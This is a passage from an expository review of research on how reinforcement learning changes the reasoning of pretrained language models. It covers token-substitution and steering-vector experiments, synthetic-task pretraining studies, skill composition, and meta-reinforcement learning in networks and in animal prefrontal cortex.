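The RL-trained Qwen3 model tends to start its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings vary. Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every answer with "Alright" and then generate the rest without help. Its accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RL.

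The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% between runs. But Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) independently found something similar in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze a Qwen mathematics model and used RL to train only one list of numbers, which they added to the network's activity at its last layer. This closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full RL training. The list worked mostly by making "To" more probable as the first word. When they started each answer with "To" and left out the trained numbers, the base model still got about three quarters of the improvement. In a Llama model the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

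A single opening word can have a large effect because a base model continues whatever text it is given, and the opening indicates what kind of text that is. Zhang and colleagues cite work that treats "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data. If that is right, that data included careful solutions that began this way, and the word makes the model more likely to write another. This would fit the view that the model learned to reason through ordinary prediction. It would also mean that the "base" model had been trained on a good deal of step-by-step reasoning before any RL, possibly including text written by models that had already been trained to reason.

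### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Most of the gain came after the opening. The next experiment compared the base model's most probable next token with the RL-trained model's at each position. The program sampled the next token from the base model unless the two differed, in which case it used the RL-trained model's most probable token. They differed at about 4% of positions.

| Help for the base model on the 120 AIME problems | Solved in one attempt | Share of RL's gain |
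|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The RL-trained model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| None, but with full RL training | 19.3% | 100% |

With only 120 problems, the true recovery rate could plausibly lie between 77% and 109%. The third row helps to explain the fourth. Choosing the base model's most likely token at the difficult points helped a little, but choosing the RL-trained model's most likely token helped much more. Avoiding the unlikely tokens that sampling sometimes picks therefore accounts for only a small part of the benefit.

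*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar replacement reproduces the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly in four pairs of models. The test guaranteed this match because both models always took their most probable token. Under that condition, replacing every token on which any two models disagree yields the second model's own text. The more useful finding is that the models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, where the token that the RL-trained model preferred was on average about the base model's second choice. Putting random alternatives at these positions did not help. In the AIME experiment, the base model's sampling could still lead the text astray, so a high recovery rate wasn't guaranteed, but the design itself would produce some recovery.

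In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team ran the replacement in both directions on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. The base model solved about 8% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a version with fairly conservative RL training solved about 25%. On average, 38 tokens per response from the RL-trained version were enough to bring the base model up to that level. In the other direction, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the RL-trained version back down. A second version, with stronger RL training, solved about 44%, and the base model needed around 280 of that version's tokens per response to match it.

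Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. In one case, a borrowed "Wait" came just after the text had reached a total of 809 and led to a check for double counting.

Inserting the word "Wait" by a simple rule did not improve the base model's accuracy. Forcing it whenever the model started a new section after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens gave 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL-trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response, but presumably at places where there is something to check.

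The base model's uncertainty at each token was a good guide to where its predictions differed most from those of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues found the same, and could recover much of the gain by using the trained model's tokens only where the base model was uncertain. The base model's uncertainty helps locate the tokens to change, but it doesn't identify the right replacements.

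### Steering a base model from the inside

Another kind of help changes a model's internal activity and lets the model choose its own words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour. One common recipe is a subtraction:

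steering vector = average activations where the behaviour occurs − average activations overall

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used this method on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding the vector for backtracking made the models abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked in a similar way. This shows that some habits of reasoning have a fairly simple representation inside a trained model, but not when that representation arose.

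Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a representation of backtracking in the base model. They gave the same reasoning texts to Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations shortly before the text changed course. The directions of the two vectors had a similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

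So the base model already represented something relevant to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. Further training seems to have connected this existing representation to the new behaviour. The training did not start from nothing, but the base model did not have the complete ability either, or the intervention should have triggered it.

Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and the distilled model was trained to imitate a stronger model, not with RL. They also found that the vector is only part of the mechanism. The distilled model sometimes backtracked without that pattern of activity, and the pattern sometimes appeared without backtracking. They suspect that the vector represents a more abstract idea, but don't know which.

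### Separating "how" from "when"

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to divide what training adds into two parts. One is a set of mechanisms, such as checking a result or setting an intermediate goal. The other is a heuristic, which determines when to use which mechanism. Their method takes the heuristic from the trained model and tries to produce the mechanisms in the base model:

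1. They collected sentences from the trained model's reasoning and had a small network sort them by their activations into 5 to 15 categories. A language model then described what the sentences in each category do.
2. For each category they trained a steering vector in the base model. The vector had to make the base model predict the trained model's next token at places where the two disagreed.
3. To solve a new problem, the base model writes the text. When the two models disagree about the next token, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the program adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations.

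A few vectors at the right moments should be enough to bring out the mechanisms if the base model can already carry them out, but they would have little to bring out if training had to build the mechanisms.

The results differed sharply with the kind of training. For four RL-trained models, the combined system recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems. The figure for distilled models was 11%. That average seems to include a ninth model, QwQ-32B, which had gone through both imitation and RL, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The comparison is most convincing among the models with 32 billion parameters, since all three started from the same base model:

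| Further training of Qwen2.5-32B | Base model on MATH500 | Base model with steering | Trained model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation also changes the mechanisms. This makes sense because RL reinforces text that the model wrote itself, while the imitation involved in distillation can push it towards steps it would hardly ever have taken. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training the vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation does.

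Tests on two RL-trained pairs showed that both the content of the vectors and their timing contributed. The full system recovered about 77% of the gap, but only 20% to 28% when it chose the category at random. With random directions in place of the trained vectors, the base model did worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap in the larger model and none in the smaller one.

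The experiment still doesn't fully separate "how" from "when". At every step, the trained model determined when to apply a vector and which category to use. Its outputs also shaped the vectors and a small network that set how strongly to apply them. Some of what the trained model learned through RL could therefore have entered the base model through the vectors, although 5 to 15 vectors can't hold the solutions to hundreds of problems.

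### Is knowing when the skill itself?

A chess player of moderate ability might win far more games with a grandmaster's advice on 4% of the moves, even if the grandmaster always recommended the player's own second choice. The player already knew how the pieces move and had considered every one of the winning moves. But few people would say the player had been strong all along, because a large part of being good at chess is choosing the right move from a few plausible ones.

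Reasoning may be similar. A student who can do algebra, check a sum and try an example can still fail at proofs by doing these things at the wrong times, and people also have to learn when planning is worth the effort. The experiments that recovered most of RL's gain on hard problems all used the RL-trained model to decide what to do next. Without that model, or with a fixed rule in its place, the base model gained little or got worse. The high recovery rates are therefore good evidence that the base model could carry out most of the steps, but not that it could choose them.

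The RL-trained models in these studies seem to have learned individual steps by predicting text, then learned from reward to choose among them more reliably. This is close to what Byrnes's argument requires. A defender of a separate outer loop can point out that learning to choose took a second training stage, though the models needed no new component for deciding when to check their work.

Reinforcement learning may have taught the model a lot even if it changed only a few tokens. Thirty-eight choices between two options can combine in about 275 billion ways. This overstates the difficulty, because the model doesn't need to get every choice right, but a base model that chose blindly would still rarely find a good combination. Each choice also affects everything that follows. When the base model in the AIME experiment borrowed 4% of its tokens, or roughly 250 per response, its responses averaged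 about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice their usual length and close to the RL-trained model's 6,500.

A better test of whether the second stage is dispensable would be to teach the model the choices without using RL or copying an RL-trained model. Akgül and colleagues come close to this. They sample answers from the base model to problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They then train it only at the positions where it was uncertain, making tokens from correct answers more probable and tokens from wrong ones less probable. With tens of problems and minutes of training on a single GPU, this matched or exceeded full RL on mathematics tests in three families of models. This is strong evidence that most of the usual RL procedure was unnecessary for these gains. But the method makes the second stage very small without removing it, because the model still gets further training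 with a new objective and still learns from success and failure, much as it would with a policy gradient.

It is unclear how far these findings extend, because nearly all the tests use mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check, and the models have between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues say that their categories lean towards mathematics, which makes other subjects hard to test. Even within mathematics, the interventions seem to capture less of the gain as models get better. Steering recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500 for the smallest RL-trained model, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. In the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment, the more strongly trained model needed about seven times as many borrowed tokens, and its training had sometimes overturned the base model's confident predictions. At the points of greatest change, more than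 80% of its top choices were still among the base model's top three, so even there RL mostly favoured tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The rest had ranked lower, and *Sparse but Critical* leaves open the possibility that these rare cases matter a lot for the improvement.

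## Training small models from scratch under controlled conditions

Experiments with borrowed tokens and steering vectors can show that a base model already has many of the parts of reasoning, but not where it got them. Outsiders don't know exactly what text the Qwen and Llama models were trained on, so when RL seems to teach one of them a new skill, the model could have already learned it from its pretraining text.

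Some researchers avoid this problem by generating all the training text themselves. The models have to be small and the tasks artificial, but the researchers can change one feature of the pretraining and see how that affects RL.

### Just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained transformers from scratch with 100 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens. A program generated arithmetic word problems for them. It first built a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then turned the graph into a story about a zoo, some schools or a film festival. A typical problem gives the number of schools of each kind in several invented cities, often in terms of one another, and the model has to work out a number that the text doesn't state. The number of arithmetic operations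 in the solution sets the difficulty.

Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, each followed by a step-by-step solution. Zhang, Neubig and Yue then trained copies of the model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges, the easiest within the pretraining range and the hardest with 17 to 20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every intermediate quantity were right, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate the scores.

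On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made single attempts more reliable but never raised pass@128, whichever range it trained on. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had solved almost nothing. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

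Problems in the range from 11 to 14 were at the model's "edge of competence", meaning the base model could solve some of them but not reliably. When RL used only familiar problems or only the hardest ones, the reward soon stopped rising.

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which helps to explain this. If the model writes six answers to each problem and each answer has a 10% chance of being right, 47% of the groups will be mixed. At 99%, only about 6% will be, and at 0.1%, only 0.6%.

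This result partly reconciles the studies of released models. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining probably covers heavily, and found that base models caught up with RL-trained models after enough attempts. The most convincing gains in the ProRL comparison came from unusual puzzles. We would expect both findings if the mathematics and programming tasks lie within a model's range and the puzzles lie near its edge. This explains why RL sometimes adds nothing, but not why it sometimes reduces the number of problems a model can solve. The loss of variety in the model's answers is a better explanation for that reduction.

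### What pretraining has to supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the pretraining while keeping the RL the same. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations gave the largest relative improvement when about a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the harder end of the familiar range. A model pretrained on hardly any of these harder problems gained little, while one pretrained on a larger share started out better, which left less for RL to improve.

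Another experiment tested whether a skill learned in one kind of story carries over to another. Pretraining included problems of every length in a common context, but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in a rare context. RL then used both contexts equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the rare context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer problems in that context. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded even for problems with 20 operations.

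The amount of exposure a model needs depends on what the examples contain, and probably on much else, so one percent isn't a general threshold. In another test, the rare context again made up only 0.1% of pretraining, but the examples included problems of every length. The model improved considerably in the rare context even when RL didn't include it.

These experiments also compared RL with more prediction, using the same amount of computation. The model either predicted worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, practised such problems for reward, or did some of each. Prediction alone, or with a little RL, did best on problems of that length. A larger share of RL did best on problems with 15 to 20 operations, for which the model had no worked solutions.

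This is fairly good evidence that a second training stage can do more than make a model produce solutions it already had more often. But it isn't evidence of a separate learning process for reasoning, because both stages trained the same parameters. Where worked solutions were available, training the model to predict them worked at least as well as the second stage's method.

### Putting two skills together

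Longer arithmetic problems mostly need more of the same steps. Composition, which means using the output of one skill as the input to another, might be harder to learn. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach it. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model rather than training one from scratch, and chose skills that its earlier training couldn't have covered.

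The researchers invented 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as "func_16". Suppose f reverses a string and g adds an x to the end. Then g(f(abc)) is cbax, while f(g(abc)) is xcba, so the model has to apply the functions in the right order.

In the first stage, Llama wrote solutions with the definitions in front of it. Yuan and colleagues then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage it saw only the names. It practised on some of the functions and took the test on combinations of the others:

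| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. Before this training, the model often left out a function or combined the functions incorrectly. Afterwards, most remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong. The skill carried over to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, provided the model had already learned the game's single steps. It then solved 35% of a harder set of Countdown problems without having practised any that combined those steps.

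Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill through RL by combining old ones. They also suggest that benchmarks of mixed difficulty can hide such learning. On problems the base model already solves, RL mostly makes correct answers more frequent, and an average over the whole benchmark may mostly reflect that effect.

The functions were new to Llama, but it had probably encountered composition in pretraining, since the text presumably included a lot of computer code, where one function often takes another's output. RL may therefore have taught it to apply composition to new functions, rather than teaching it composition from nothing. That would still be a useful skill, and the base model rarely managed it.

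### Does composition need reward?

In this experiment, the model learned only by imitating its own correct answers, so the failure of imitation doesn't show that prediction can't teach composition. Tsilivis and colleagues used a similar method on parity, and it worked well. One difference from GRPO is that imitating correct answers never directly lowers the probability of wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is why imitation failed.

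Better examples can change the result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar string task with four nested functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice as much training. Supervised training on composed problems reached 40% with all the functions and 48% with an easier set of functions, and adding RL raised these figures to about 50% and 61%. In this case, the model learned most of its skill at composition by prediction, and RL made little progress without that earlier training.

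Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide the clearest counter-example to Yuan et al. in *Select and Improve*. They gave a small Qwen model problems in an arithmetic with only eleven numbers, each with a made-up label, so that it couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems had several parts, with the answer to each part used in the next. RL greatly improved the model's accuracy on problems with three to five parts if it had already seen worked solutions to two-part problems. But RL didn't improve accuracy when the model had seen only one-part problems, even though it had learned the skills each part required.

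The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because they started RL on problems of different lengths. Yuan et al. started with problems of two functions, which the model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three to five parts. If the model almost never solved problems that long, RL had few correct answers to reinforce. RL on two-part problems might have succeeded, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

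Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested how RL chooses between methods. Some of their problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind and working backwards suits the second. The model learned one method or both from worked solutions with 2 to 5 steps, then took a test on problems with 6 to 9 steps:

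| Methods in the worked solutions | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained on both methods at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it matched the method to the problem. It then got better at carrying the methods out, but only when RL used the longer problems. A model trained on only one method never learned the other. The experiment shows, on a small scale, a model learning when to use a mechanism. Because the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, they know that the mechanisms came from prediction.

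Most other studies also find that practising skills separately isn't enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills by RL usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the models for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that reply, finding that RL on individual skills may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, while RL on composed tasks also improves the individual skills.

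The structure of a composition matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) analysed Countdown solutions as trees, in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and could produce trees of new shapes. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled with right-heavy trees, such as 30 − (25 − (4 × 3)). A model writing this expression from left to right must commit to 30 before working out what to subtract from it. That might explain the difficulty, since the star-graph task was also hard when a model had to write its first choice before the steps that justified it.

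*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reasonably concludes from this debate that RL may still be able to teach a base model a complete solution it never produces, because the model may have all the necessary skills separately. Abdulsalam and colleagues reached a similar view by studying models trained on an artificial grammar, where they knew all the pretraining data. Researchers now disagree mostly about how much help a model needs before RL can teach it such a solution.

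### Should reward come first?

All these experiments follow the usual order of training on prediction before reward. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that this order is a mistake. Most text on the internet gives the results of people's thinking but not the thinking that led to them. A model that learns to predict such text may pick up superficial patterns. If trained on "5+3=8; 2+1=3; 4+7=11", for instance, it may learn which symbols tend to follow one another without learning to add.

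They fear that RL can't fully undo this. Prediction may leave the model in a "local minimum", a state that every small change makes worse, though much better states exist further away. RL starts from what the model already tends to write, so it may never try a very different way of reasoning.

Their main analogy is with two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved through RL. Its successor AlphaZero began with random play, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. But AlphaZero also differed in other ways, including its network design, so the comparison can't show that skipping the human games made it stronger.

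Han and colleagues therefore ran their own test on a small 9×9 board. One program learned from reward alone. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from reward, with a penalty for moving too far from what it had imitated. In effect it maximised

R − βD

where R is the reward, D measures how far its choices have moved from the imitated ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The program that learned from reward alone won 66% of games when β was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5. It won every game against a program that had only imitated.

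The penalty seems to explain much of this. A stronger penalty made the program worse, and Han and colleagues concede that both programs could end up equally good with no penalty and unlimited training. But they argue that language models need the penalty because without it they can learn to write gibberish that earns a high reward.

Another experiment used a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to pick, from four options, a vector at right angles to a given one. Two vectors are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For example, [−2, −1, 0] and [0, 0, 2] are at right angles because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The base model scored 89% on new problems, and reinforcement learning (RL) raised this to 93%. When the model was first trained on questions paired with bare answers and then with RL, it scored 100% on the training problems but only 80%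 on new ones.

This shows that the wrong kind of imitation can do harm. The model had learned to answer at once and didn't go back to writing out steps during RL, so there was no reasoning for reward to improve. But the harm came more from the examples than from prediction itself. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama to predict solutions that contained checking and backtracking, RL worked better afterwards. The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when training starts with reward, since both versions of the Qwen model had already gone through ordinary pretraining.

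Han and colleagues also offer some evidence from large models. They asked models available in early 2025 to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. Most did badly. OpenAI's o1 did much better on some tasks, such as copying a string, but it almost never sorted a list correctly. Those models are long out of date. Even at the time, o1's success fit their argument poorly, because o1 had been trained in the usual order, first on prediction and then with RL.

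A language model trained on reward from the start has to find its first correct answer by chance. There are about 10²³ possible five-token answers with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 if the vocabulary has only ten symbols. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial games that use few symbols, making them gradually harder, and then transferring the resulting habits of reasoning to language. They also propose splitting the system into a store of knowledge and a reasoning network with a small working memory.

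That reasoning network would be closer to a separate reasoning learner than anything in today's language models. But the proposal is untested, and Han and colleagues justify it by what the network should learn from, not by a need for a new learning algorithm. They also note that training by reward takes far more computation than training on existing text, and that habits from artificial games may not carry over to language. Knowledge and reasoning may also be hard to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup instead of a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people usually do.

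### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, bring reward into pretraining in a less radical way. RLP stands for reinforcement learning pre-training. The model stops at some point in an ordinary text and writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token. The thought earns a reward if it makes the real next token more probable:

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context)

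Here x is the token that comes next, p is the model's prediction after the thought, and p̄ is the prediction of a slightly older, averaged copy of the model without the thought. If the thought raises the probability of x from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

The model writes several thoughts at each chosen point, and training makes the better ones more probable, much as in GRPO. On average, the reward equals how much thinking reduces the ordinary prediction loss. Nobody has to check answers, so the method works on web pages as well as on mathematics problems. The model still learns to predict text, and also learns which thoughts help it do so.

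Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, whereas further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Because the model writes thoughts during RLP, which takes a lot of computation, they also compared the two methods using equal computation, with ordinary pretraining getting 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% against 38.0% on a slightly different average.

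The models then went through the usual later stages, imitation of worked solutions and RL with checked answers. The RLP model reached 42.5%, compared with 39.3% for the original and 39.9% for the one with more ordinary pretraining. Its advantage survived but shrank. The lead shrank much more for a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, from 18.5 points to 2.8. Part of the early gain may therefore have come from habits that the later stages teach anyway, such as thinking before answering.

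RLP worked slightly better without a penalty for moving away from the original model than with one. This bears on Han and colleagues' argument because it shows that, at least in this setting, a language model could learn from reward without being kept close to its original behavior.

RLP weakens the case for a separate reasoning stage. Its reward comes from the same text as ordinary prediction, so a developer could in principle use both throughout training. If that worked, reasoning wouldn't need its own stage, though it might still need a second objective. The experiments haven't tested this, because RLP started from models already trained on trillions of tokens, and its updates temporarily replaced ordinary prediction instead of running alongside it. A model with random parameters couldn't write a useful thought, so some ordinary prediction probably has to come first.

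### From toy tasks to large models

Experiments with synthetic data can show that a kind of training can produce a result, but not that it did so in a particular large model. After training with rewards, 100-million-parameter transformers could solve longer problems than any they had been trained on, but a larger network might have learned to do this from prediction alone or needed less training.

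The numbers are even less likely to carry over. In the experiment on rare contexts, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens. The Nemotron model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so 100 million would be 0.0005% of its data. Nobody knows whether a large model needs examples to make up a certain share of its training data or a certain total amount, and the answer could change the estimate by a factor of thousands.

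Artificial tasks are also tidier than real reasoning. Their problems get harder mainly by getting longer, and every solution uses operations that the researchers chose in advance. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that correct solutions to longer problems had less familiar structures, but those solutions still used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A mathematician sometimes has to invent a concept before a proof becomes possible, and none of these tasks tests that. The pretraining text also included neat worked solutions, which ordinary text often lacks.

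*Composition-RL* (2026) tested larger models on more natural problems, made by joining existing problems so that the answer to one is used in the next. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after RL on pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. This suggests that practising composition can help larger models as well as tiny networks. But the larger models' pretraining data is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether RL taught them to compose or strengthened something they had already learned.

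## Networks and brains that learn to learn

A language model stores what it learns in training in its parameters. But a network can also get better at a task while doing it, even if its parameters stay fixed, because its activity at one step can affect what it does at the next. If slow training produces a network that learns quickly in this way, there seem to be two learning processes, one of which created the other. This is probably the best case for two levels of learning.

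### How slow training can produce a fast learner

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers. Each lever pays out with its own probability, which the player doesn't know. A player with 100 pulls has to use some of them to find out which lever is better, and should then mostly pull that one.

A recurrent network can play this game because it feeds its own activity back in at the next step, so it can keep a record of what has happened. Imagine a network with a single unit. It pulls the left lever if the unit's activity, h, is positive and the right lever if h is negative. After each pull the activity becomes

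h ← 0.9h + co

where c is +1 for left and −1 for right, and o is +1 for a payout and −1 for nothing.

Suppose h starts at 0, and the network happens to pull left and wins. This raises h to 1, so the network pulls left again. This time it loses, and h falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The network switches to the right lever and wins twice, which takes h to about −1.98. When the right lever fails once, h rises only to −0.78, so the network keeps pulling right. It has found the lever that seems better without changing its only parameter, 0.9.

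That number determines how the network learns. If it were 0, the network would respond only to the latest pull and switch after every loss. If it were close to 1, old results would count almost as much as new ones, which helps when payout probabilities are stable but hurts when they keep changing. A slow learning algorithm could find a suitable number by having the network play thousands of bandits and adjusting the number towards values that earn more.

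Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a much larger network and no hand-written rule for updating its activity. Training repeated these steps:

1. A program draws a new bandit with random payout probabilities.
2. The network plays it for a fixed number of pulls. Its input includes its last action and the resulting reward, and its activity carries over from one pull to the next.
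3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over whole games.
4. The program clears the activity before the next bandit.

Since every bandit is new, the parameters can't store which lever is best. They can only store a good way of finding out.

After training, Duan and colleagues compared the network with methods that people had designed for bandits. One of these, the Gittins index, is optimal for an endless version of the game in which later rewards count for less, though in practice they had to approximate it. The table gives the average total reward on 1,000 bandits:

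| Bandit | Random pulls | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did about as well as the Gittins index except on the largest bandits. To find out why it fell short there, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and this network matched the index's performance. The shortfall therefore came from the slow level, where reinforcement learning had failed to find a better fast learner that the network could run.

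The method also worked on tasks with sequences of decisions. In random artificial worlds with ten states and five actions, the network beat every hand-designed method when it had ten short episodes in each world, but fell behind the best of them when it had 100 episodes. In another test, it had to find a target in a maze it hadn't seen, using only images. The best strategy there is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next.

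All of this learning applies to new problems of a familiar kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) describes the effect as adapting to new tasks "of the same kind" without changing the weights (parameters). There is no reason to expect a network trained on bandits to be good at algebra.

### The prefrontal cortex as a fast learner

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain works in a similar way. Their paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, is about the region at the front of the brain that neuroscientists associate with planning and working memory. In meta-reinforcement learning, one reinforcement learning process produces a second, faster one.

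The proposal gives dopamine a new role. In the standard account, this chemical signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and the signal gradually changes connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues accept that slow process. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), they add that the changes in connections plausibly give rise to a second learning process in the activity of the prefrontal network, which can adapt much faster.

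Wang and colleagues based one of their simulations on Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, published in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one with food under it, and had several tries before Harlow brought out a new pair. After hundreds of pairs, the monkey usually needed only one try to learn which object to choose. Wang and colleagues' network, trained on a version of this task with images, also came to need only one try.

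Another simulation is more relevant to planning. In the "two-step" task, a first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and the reward depends on the place. Suppose a player chooses A, ends up in the unusual place and gets a reward. A learner that simply repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while one that takes into account how the task works will choose B, because B usually leads to that place. The network was trained with an algorithm of the first kind, but once trained, it tended to behave like the second. So a simple, slow learning process can produce a faster and more sophisticated one.

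These simulations matched a range of puzzling results about dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, but those results were already published, and other models might match them too. Researchers had to run new experiments to test whether the brain separates the two processes.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, studied mice that chose between two water spouts. One spout was more likely to give water, and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice got better at following these changes. They were learning both within each session and across sessions.

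Hattori and colleagues used light to activate an inhibitor in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, in mice. The inhibitor blocks a common way for connections between neurons to strengthen. Five mice that received this treatment after every choice for 30 training sessions learned the task more slowly than five control mice. When the researchers activated the inhibitor in another five mice that were already experts, they detected no change in performance, and the mice could still adjust to recent rewards. But when they briefly silenced the same region in expert mice, the mice largely stopped using recent rewards to choose.

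Hattori and colleagues conclude that two reinforcement learning algorithms exist side by side in the orbitofrontal cortex, one based on changing connections and one based on activity. The experiment is good evidence that fast and slow learning depend on different mechanisms there, but weaker evidence that the fast process runs entirely in activity. As they note, the inhibitor doesn't block every kind of change in connections. It also acted only in this region, so connections elsewhere might have been changing from trial to trial while the orbitofrontal cortex passed on the results.

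Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex while four rats looked for rewards in a maze with three patches. In the main phase of the experiment, the chance of a reward in a patch fell the longer a rat stayed there and recovered once it went to another. At first the rats tended to stay until the rewards ran out. Later they would leave a good patch, briefly visit a poorer one and then return, even if the poorer one had just given them a reward.

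The rats' brain activity changed along with their strategy. Early on, a reward and a missing reward shifted the pattern of activity in opposite directions. After the rats had learned the rule, both shifted it towards leaving the patch. The pattern also began to reset while a rat was heading to a new patch, before the rat could know whether there was a reward. The rats had changed how they learned from rewards, and the change showed up in how the network's activity developed over time. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether altered connections were responsible.

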